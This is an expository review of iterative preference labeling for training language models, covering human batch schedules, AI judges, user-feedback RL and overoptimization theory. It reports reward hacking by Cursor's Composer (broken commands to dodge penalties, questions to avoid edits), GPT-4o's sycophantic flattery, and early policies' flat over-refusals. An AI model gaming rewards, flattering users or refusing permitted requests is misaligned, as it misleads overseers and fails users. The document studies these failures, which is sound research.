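The weekly rounds collected no red-teaming comparisons, so everything the reward model learned about harmful requests came from older data. This mattered because the policies had already over-optimized on harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the labeled data, but their helpfulness scores could still rise.

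More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped. Red-teamers chose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. As a result, the data after the first exchange had few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining what was wrong with it and trying to change the person's mind. The reward model learned what to avoid, so a flat refusal was enough to get a high score. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that future projects ask people to choose the best answer instead.

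### Testing the new labels

Labelers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on the two earlier sets. But the newer policies were trained on about 20% more data, and the team had improved its training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new labels.

Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and another on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and labelers preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

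This is the best evidence from the early language-model projects that the source of the labels matters, because both sides had the same amount of data. It does not show how much the weekly schedule contributed. A third of the mix came from best-of-N selection, which needs no policy training, and the team did not test a mix without it. The team also did not compare five weekly batches with a single large batch labeled on one improved policy.

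The group of labelers also changed during the project, and the team thinks its labelers probably improved over time, so the newer labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the policy. There could also have been an opposite effect, because the team discouraged repetition and experienced workers may have drifted toward more unusual conversations.

The falling accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% are harder to interpret. They suggest that better answers are harder to rank. The team was optimistic about this because labels on such answers should teach the reward model distinctions that it couldn't learn from earlier data. But people also disagree more about answers of similar quality, as OpenAI had found in its summarization project, so some of the seven-point drop may be noise in the labels, which no reward model could predict.

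Even with new labels every week, the policy's reward model score rose much faster during training than labelers' preference for it. Much of the gap arose because the policy wrote only the final answer in each training conversation, which other models had helped to write, while in testing labelers talked with the two competing policies from beginning to end. When the team scored the test conversations, the reward model's predictions came much closer to labelers' choices, but they were still somewhat too high.

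### Checking the writing instead of the labels

OpenAI had worked hard in 2020 to teach labelers to agree with its researchers, while Anthropic mostly let people use their own judgment about what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic's team started with workers in the United States who had a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk. About 20 of them had produced around 80% of the data, and the team read their conversations to check for sophistication and variety. It assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers.

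The workers who passed joined a "select" group of around 30, about half of them hired through Upwork. The researchers talked to this group every day on Slack, where they announced tasks and discussed difficult cases. They filtered the labels only by discarding comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available preference.

Researchers agreed with the labelers on about 63% of a sample of roughly 320 comparisons. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.54 in OpenAI's 2020 project. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, but they suspect the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

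The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, probably because individual mistakes partly cancel out when a model trains on many people's choices. This would help explain how the project succeeded with such noisy labels, and it is a reason to collect more labels rather than check each one. But averaging cannot remove mistakes that most labelers make. For example, Anthropic's labelers often preferred answers that included web links, even when the links didn't work.

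Benchmark questions like Scale's did not suit the project, because every conversation was different and the policies changed so often that the answers were a "moving target". Anthropic had labelers review one another's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the answers to their questions were harder to compare. Using those scores would have penalized some of the most useful workers.

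Skipping these checks also removed a delay, because the team could use a comparison as soon as the labeler clicked on an answer, without waiting for a second person's opinion. The researchers do not give this as a reason for their approach, but it must have made weekly rounds easier.

The method of payment also affected speed. The team paid Mechanical Turk workers per task and Upwork workers usually by the hour. The select group had similar numbers of each, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80% to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. They took on more work and had a financial reason to finish conversations quickly. The team found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay.

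### People waiting for the model

Labelers sometimes had to wait for the computers. With an ordinary policy, a labeler can start reading as soon as the first words appear. With best-of-16 selection, the system has to write and score all sixteen answers before it can show the highest-scoring one. Workers paid per task told Anthropic that these conversations took longer, and the team raised their pay.

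The delay also affected comparisons between models. If one answer appeared much sooner than the other, a labeler might favor one of them for reasons unrelated to quality. The team therefore held back the faster answer until both were ready, so labelers had to wait for the slower model.

With a trained policy, this computation happens before the conversation. The policy writes one answer at a time, and the team roughly estimated that the policies from the weekly rounds were at least as good as choosing the best of 64 answers from the starting model. Labelers could therefore judge better answers without waiting for 64 attempts at each one. Faster computers can shorten this wait, but not the time people spend reading.

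### Llama 2: fourteen weekly batches

Meta used a similar schedule for the chat version of Llama 2, with far more labelers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. The table shows five of the batches.

| Batch | Comparisons in the batch | Total so far | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
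| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

The batches grew because Meta added labelers and the existing ones became faster with practice. More than half of the comparisons came from the last four weeks. The third batch contained more comparisons than Anthropic collected in all its weekly rounds.

At 250 words a minute, reading two average answers from Llama 2's last batch takes roughly a minute and a half. Reading all of the batch's nearly 250,000 comparisons would take around 6,500 hours, or a week's full-time work for about 160 people, not counting the time to write prompts. Anthropic's answers were much shorter, averaging about 88 tokens, so its 4,400 comparisons a week would take only about 39 hours to read, or one person's full-time work. The number of people a project needed therefore depended on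 more than its weekly schedule.

Before each new round of policy training, Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons using the latest policies, to keep the reward model "on-distribution". They based this on earlier research and did not compare their schedule with a single large batch of labels.

Meta collected the 14 batches of labels for five main versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or about one version for every three batches. Labels can therefore arrive weekly without a new policy every week.

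While waiting for its first batches of labels, the Llama 2 team trained reward models on public comparison datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It kept using them alongside its own labels because it saw no sign that the public data made the reward model worse on Llama 2's answers, and because the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

### What Meta's labelers compared

Labelers wrote a prompt and chose between two answers, recording whether the better one was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta used these comparisons instead of the rankings OpenAI used for InstructGPT because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. To make the answers more varied, it generated them with different versions of the model and different amounts of randomness. Meta also included the previous policy and its replacement in the next batch, so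 it could use the training labels to check whether the new policy was an improvement, without collecting extra labels.

As the policies improved, labelers found it harder to choose. Over the batches, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell, so each label became less informative. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the reward model predicted the labeler's choice 81% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible, which is barely better than guessing.

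Meta had labelers start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, partly to teach the model new skills. The last batches therefore differed from the first in both their prompts and the policies that produced the answers, which makes it difficult to separate the value of fresh answers from that of better prompts.

The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It also adjusted the training loss to use the strength of each preference:

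$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is zero for a negligible preference and larger for a strong one, which pushes the scores further apart when the labeler saw a clear difference. Average accuracy on the helpfulness test rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the smaller of two margins the team tried.

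### Training Llama 2's policies

Until version 4, the team improved its policies only through rejection sampling fine-tuning. The latest policy generated several answers to each prompt, and the team trained it to produce the one the reward model scored highest. Anthropic's best-of-N selection, by contrast, chose an answer to show the labeler but did not train the policy on it. After version 4, Meta ran PPO on the policy that rejection sampling had produced.

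Training only on the newest answers made the model forget some skills. Version 3 learned entirely from answers that version 2 had written, and it became worse at rhyming in poems, among other things. The team says it solved the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

PPO took less time than labeling. One iteration on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 330 seconds on average, and runs lasted between 200 and 400 iterations. A run on that model would therefore take about 18 to 37 hours, so it could finish well within the week that Meta spent collecting a batch. These figures exclude reward model training, rejection sampling and the evaluation of trial runs.

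Meta also checked for over-optimization with a second reward model trained on varied public data, a test similar to Anthropic's split-data test. If the main score had risen and the second had not, the policy would probably have been exploiting the main reward model. Touvron and colleagues saw no such gap and suggest that their repeated updates may have prevented it. That is plausible, but a KL penalty and a limit on training length could have had the same effect.

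By the third version, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, but the team warns that these models may have been biased toward Llama 2. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version still won more than 60% of the time, though by a smaller margin. Human judges rated the two about level on helpfulness. They preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called it a tie 31.5% of the time. The labeling schedule was only one factor in the several months of work that led to this result.

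### Meta's later models

Meta kept working in rounds for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons and new examples of good answers. After each round, the team made the prompts harder, targeting areas where the model was weak. Labelers could also edit the answer they preferred, or ask the model to improve it, which produced rankings of three answers with the edited one first.

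Meta trained its reward models on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. If an old policy wrote both answers, the pair may correct mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, which would explain why Meta left out the older batches. A reward model can still learn what people generally like from an old comparison and apply it to new answers.

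For Llama 2, Meta kept comparisons of similar answers and gave them a margin of zero. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, quotes Meta as saying that it removed such comparisons before training Llama 3's reward models.

The survey cites Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons. For Llama 3, it cites only Meta's general statement that it had improved the quantity and quality of its data, along with a quote from Meta that most of the training data was model-generated. The survey calls the model card for Llama 4, released in 2025, vague and notes that it mentions only that Meta used language-model classifiers to select good prompts and answers.

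## Faster labels from AI judges and product users

Meta collected batches of labels for Llama 2 about once a week. A language model can judge answers much faster, and a popular product gets reactions from its users all day. Either source removes paid labelers from the repeated part of training, but the research team then loses people it could train, question and replace.

### A reward model that stands in for people

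Open research groups can seldom afford labelers for even one round. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives them a recipe for running several rounds without human labelers, using a reward model trained on existing public comparisons to label each new round.

The public data came from ten datasets with about 849,000 comparisons in total. People made the choices in four of them, which supply about a third of the pairs. In one of those four, Reddit readers' votes showed which of two comments was better. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labeled the other six, so the stand-in for human judgment learned mostly from AI judgments.

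The reward model had 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, it picked the better answer in 99% of ordinary chat pairs, 88% of safety pairs and 86% of reasoning pairs, but only 65% of a harder set of chat pairs.

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the team had fine-tuned on public instruction data. Each of three rounds went as follows:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 new prompts.
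2. The reward model scored them all, and the highest and lowest became a comparison.
3. DPO trained the policy on all the comparisons collected so far.

That makes 320,000 answers per round. If they were as long as those in Llama 2's last batch, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to read them. The team also continued training from the previous round's policy instead of starting over, as Anthropic had in 2022, and this halved the training time with no visible loss.

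The table gives win rates on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a reference model.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| DPO on one fixed dataset | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Three rounds | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Three rounds, penalty for long answers | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, a different reward model | 20.7% | 24.3% |

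Three rounds beat a single fixed dataset on both benchmarks, but the fixed dataset was Nectar, a separate public collection. The gap therefore combines the effect of fresh answers with the effect of different prompts and labels. The benchmarks' judge may also favor the same kinds of answers as the GPT models that labeled much of the training data.

The results depend heavily on the judge. In the last row, with an older reward model that favored long answers more strongly and was weaker at reasoning, three rounds did worse on AlpacaEval than the fixed dataset.

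New rounds give the policy comparisons of its own latest answers, but this reward model gets no new information about what people like. If it overrates long answers in the first round, it still does in the third, when the policy is writing longer ones. Dong and colleagues saw this length bias grow over the rounds. Subtracting a small amount from an answer's score for each character shortened answers by 42%, which improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on the other.

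The team could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, but scores on academic tests then fell significantly. It chose which model to present by having people look at answers to randomly chosen prompts.

### Written principles instead of harmlessness labels

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming labels had taught its policies to give flat refusals, and correcting that with human data would have required collecting new labels under new instructions. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried replacing those labels with written principles in *Constitutional AI*. One of their stated aims was to shorten each iteration by removing the need for new human labels when the objective changed.

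The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people or models wrote to provoke harmful replies. The model then criticizes its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, and the team fine-tunes a policy on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, this policy writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle picked at random from a set of 16. One principle, for example, asks for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities the model assigns to the two answers become the label. If it gives answer A 70%, the reward model is trained to predict 70% for A. This worked much better than using a label of 100% for A.

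The AI judge produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The team mixed them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people, then trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human harmlessness labels. The new policies also almost never evaded a question.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI labels. The human labels were collected when the instructions rewarded evasion, but crowdworkers in the final tests were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. This also shows the advantage of written principles, since a team can rewrite a sentence and have the AI relabel everything, while old human labels still reflect the old instructions.

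Policies still over-optimized when trained too long, becoming harsh toward people who asked about sensitive subjects or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Anthropic's earlier policies, trained on human labels, had a similar fault. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

People still wrote 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts and 135,296 helpfulness prompts, supplied every helpfulness label, and made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate 24 versions of the policies. The researchers chose the principles themselves, in what they call an ad hoc way, and recommended that a wider group choose them in future.

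### Human and AI labels in the same training pipeline

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested whether AI labels work as well as human ones when everything else is equal, which Constitutional AI had not done. Using the public data from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's chat project, they trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and then trained a policy against each.

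| Human verdict | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is a tie. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

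PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs. The researchers compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's project, but they tested PaLM 2 only on easier pairs, where the human labeler had been highly confident. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with the human label only 63% of the time. Smaller versions in particular tended to favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

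The team also tried having the judge score the policy's answers during training, with no reward model at all. The judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average over the probabilities it gives each rating:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8 gets 7.5. The team then rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

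People preferred summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model with the same judge. Lee's team suggests that the reward model loses information when it learns from the judge's labels, and that it becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct scoring collects labels fully online, without the queue of questions that OpenAI needed in 2019. However, the judge does not change during training, so the policy can still exploit its mistakes.

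### Where AI judges agree with people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much like the formula used earlier for OpenAI's labelers.

AI judges do well on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether answers broke a specified rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), about as well as the people agreed with one another. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how a chatbot responds when a user disagrees with it, and reports a kappa of 0.52 between an AI judge and an expert, against 0.54 between two experts. When the two experts gave the same answer, the judge usually gave it too. On one question with four categories, the judge matched the experts' shared answer only 45% of the time, but merging the categories into two raised this to 85%.

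Judgments of quality are harder. On the quality of short stories, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found 89.9% agreement between the AI judge and people, slightly below the 91.6% between people. On diversity, the judge did slightly better than individual people, partly because the researchers compared it with the people's combined verdict, which smooths out individual quirks.

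The gap widens when the task needs expertise. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving software interfaces and was too lenient, approving 43% of those that people had rejected. Adding a sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, compared with 0.72 between experts.

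The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) erred in the opposite direction. When experts decided that an answer had met a requirement, the three judges agreed with them only 22% to 49% of the time. GPT-5-Thinking's overall preferences matched the experts' majority in 75% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's did in 50%. A correction that works for one judge on one task could therefore make another judge worse.

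An average agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge's errors follow a pattern, which matters most in training. Random errors partly cancel out, as they probably did with Anthropic's labelers, but a judge that consistently prefers longer answers pushes the policy toward longer answers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) lists length, position and leniency among the known biases. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a different work from the textbook of that name, treats AI labels as a biased substitute for human ones and describes new methods for correcting many of them with a small amount of carefully collected human data.

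Another approach is to keep only labels on which several judges agree. On grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports that unanimous votes by three AI judges matched the human consensus 77% of the time, compared with 58% for split votes. The test used only 50 pairs of each type. The filter also discards close comparisons, which become more common as the policy improves.

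People still write the rules and check the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used AI models to label comparisons and gave them nearly the same guidelines it gave its human annotators, plus up to eight labeled examples. Each check in these studies covered 90 to 320 items, which a few experts can finish while other work continues. But a check on one policy's answers may not hold for the next policy, whose answers are different, so a careful team would repeat it. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

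### Programmers who accept or reject suggestions

Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it if its confidence is high enough. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on users' responses to its suggestions.

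Their aim was to show fewer unwanted suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so it is better to show nothing. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of edits elsewhere in the code.

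Cursor's users react to every suggestion they see, so the team needs no reward model and trains on their reactions directly:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta) \cdot R(s, a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters. The update makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalized ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current policy, so after each update the team has to deploy the new policy to users and collect their reactions. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

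The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit is fewer interruptions. For example, if they used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. Since the reward was built around acceptance, the figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

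Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that a cycle takes about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a test that gave users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these small changes.

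Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in the reward. The team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. The team began counting those examples as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have dropped sharply, but the team noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

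Accepting a line of code is quick, and programmers have their own reasons to reject bad code. Reactions in chat are less informative. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a Meta team describes users' emoji reactions as sparse and sometimes adversarial. The team therefore trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. Optimizing for reactions still led to reward hacking. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. Training on this feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

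### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

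The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it.

The trial was unlikely to catch this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on which a model trained to earn approval should do well. OpenAI's GPT-2 project had a similar weakness in 2019, because labelers from one service both trained and evaluated the policies.

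The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days in a product with 500 million weekly users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

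### The quality problems of 2019 at higher speed

Some of the problems Ziegler and colleagues had with live labels are easier to solve now. A researcher can change an AI judge's instructions and have it relabel the same fixed set of answers, and so look for a fault in the reward model without waiting for people. Cursor's users judge code they need for their own work, whereas the 2019 freelancers gained by finishing quickly.

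Worse, a company can't train its users, and it has no agreed answer to check a thumbs-up against. OpenAI could at least write instructions for its freelancers, and Scale could drop those who did badly on questions with known answers.

Finding the fault still takes time. OpenAI needed about three days from the start of the release to decide that GPT-4o was misbehaving. In that time, a team releasing a new policy every five hours would go through about 14 versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. The team could also replace a bad version sooner, but only after someone recognized the problem. Before GPT-4o's release, the expert testers who talked to the model came closest to recognizing it.

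## How many rounds of fresh labels are needed

Each round adds another wait for labelers, so a team that can stop after three rounds instead of six halves its waiting. The value of another round depends on how far a policy can train against one reward model before that model's scores become misleading. Measuring this in detail with human labels costs too much, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a large reward model provides the labels instead.

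### How long one reward model lasts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, as the true scores. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized policies against those models. Since the gold model can score any answer with little compute, they could track the true score throughout training.

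Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. With PPO, the gain in true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score rises, levels off and then falls. Gao's team attributes the fall mostly to distribution shift, and $\beta$ measures that damage. For best-of-N selection, the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The team fitted it on selections from up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held.

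Setting the slope of the PPO formula to zero gives the point where a policy should stop:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the peak comes at $d \approx 2.7$, or about 7.4 nats. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak moves to about 20 nats and is about a third higher. The curve is flat near the top. At half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, the policy already has 85% of the peak gain for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A team that can get new labels should therefore refresh the reward model well before the peak.

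PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection to reach the same true score, so the formula gives no universal limit in nats, and a distance that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. Larger policies reached their peak true score at about the same distance as smaller ones, which suggests that a larger policy does not by itself need fresh labels more often.

A KL penalty did not raise the true score at any given distance. It only stopped the policy earlier. Stopping earlier still helps a run that would otherwise go too far, so this finding is compatible with InstructGPT, whose policies did badly without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

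More labels also reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones did not. Gao's team could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons gathered in advance and a limit of $K$ nats on the policy's drift, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

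$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The policy can usefully drift up to $\log M$ nats. Beyond that, the labels contain too little information to guide it, and it risks over-optimizing. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. Ignoring constants, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 10%.

The team tested how the peak gains depend on $M$, using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the gains far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. With the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so it is less certain that the gains follow the square root of $\log M$ than that they grow slowly with $M$.

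Their proof treats each answer's quality as independent of the others', so finding a good answer gives no information about where better ones might be. A new round of labels depends on that information. The formula therefore describes how slowly results improve as a single batch grows, and the team leaves collection in several rounds to future work.

Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao's PPO formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true score.

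### What splitting the training adds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of new rounds. Suppose a team covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. Each stage gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log (d/k))$, and adding up all $k$ stages gives

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra rounds are worth $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. If the total distance is the one at which a single reward model would peak, the gain from $k$ rounds is $1 + \log k$ times the gain from one:

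| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain, relative to one round | 1 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.39 | 2.61 | 3.08 |
| Added by the last round | | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of extra rounds. The calculation holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constant across rounds, although a better policy has less left to gain and its answers are harder to tell apart. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which exaggerates the benefit of very short stages. Gao's team expects the estimate to fail beyond some number of rounds, but does not know how many.

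The calculation also assumes that each round continues from the last policy, so that the distances add up. It therefore does not describe Anthropic's schedule in 2022, when it trained its policies from scratch every week. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations with a gold model in which restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it gave the policy less freedom to improve. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

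New rounds reduce only the losses that $\beta$ measures. Gao's team points out that they don't reduce the losses in $\alpha$, such as those from ordinary noise in the reward model. These simulations also define the gold model as the truth, so none of them includes labelers who want something different from the researchers, as when GPT-2's labelers rewarded copying.

### Four or five batches for a million choices

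Statisticians had asked a similar question about medical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and wait for one group's results before planning the next. They study it as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

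A learner that sees every result before making its next choice can keep its regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ choices between two arms, even in the worst case. This is the minimax rate. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, worked out what happens if the learner sees results only at the end of each of $M$ batches. The worst-case regret then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

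$$T^{\,1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}$$

The exponent approaches one half very quickly, so about $\log_2 \log T$ batches are enough to match a learner that sees each result immediately. For a million choices, $\log T$ is 13.8 and $\log_2 \log T$ is 3.8. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Exponent | Regret over a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
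| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| One result at a time | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The batches have to be very unequal. With four, they would contain about 1,600, 61,500, 335,000 and 602,000 choices. Each batch is large enough to separate arms that the previous one could not. Four equal batches could lead to a regret of around 250,000, because the learner would make a quarter of its choices before learning anything.

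Perchet's team gives the example of a trial that measures infections six months after treatment, which would take 1.5 years with their batch sizes. A standard algorithm that revises its choice of treatment more often could need 56 batches, or 28 years. In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their method did better with five batches than that algorithm did with about 50.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of arms. They proved that about $\log \log T$ batches are necessary and sufficient, and that choosing the batch sizes as results come in hardly helps. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) has a similar result for payoffs that are a weighted sum of known features, a setting closer to a reward model.

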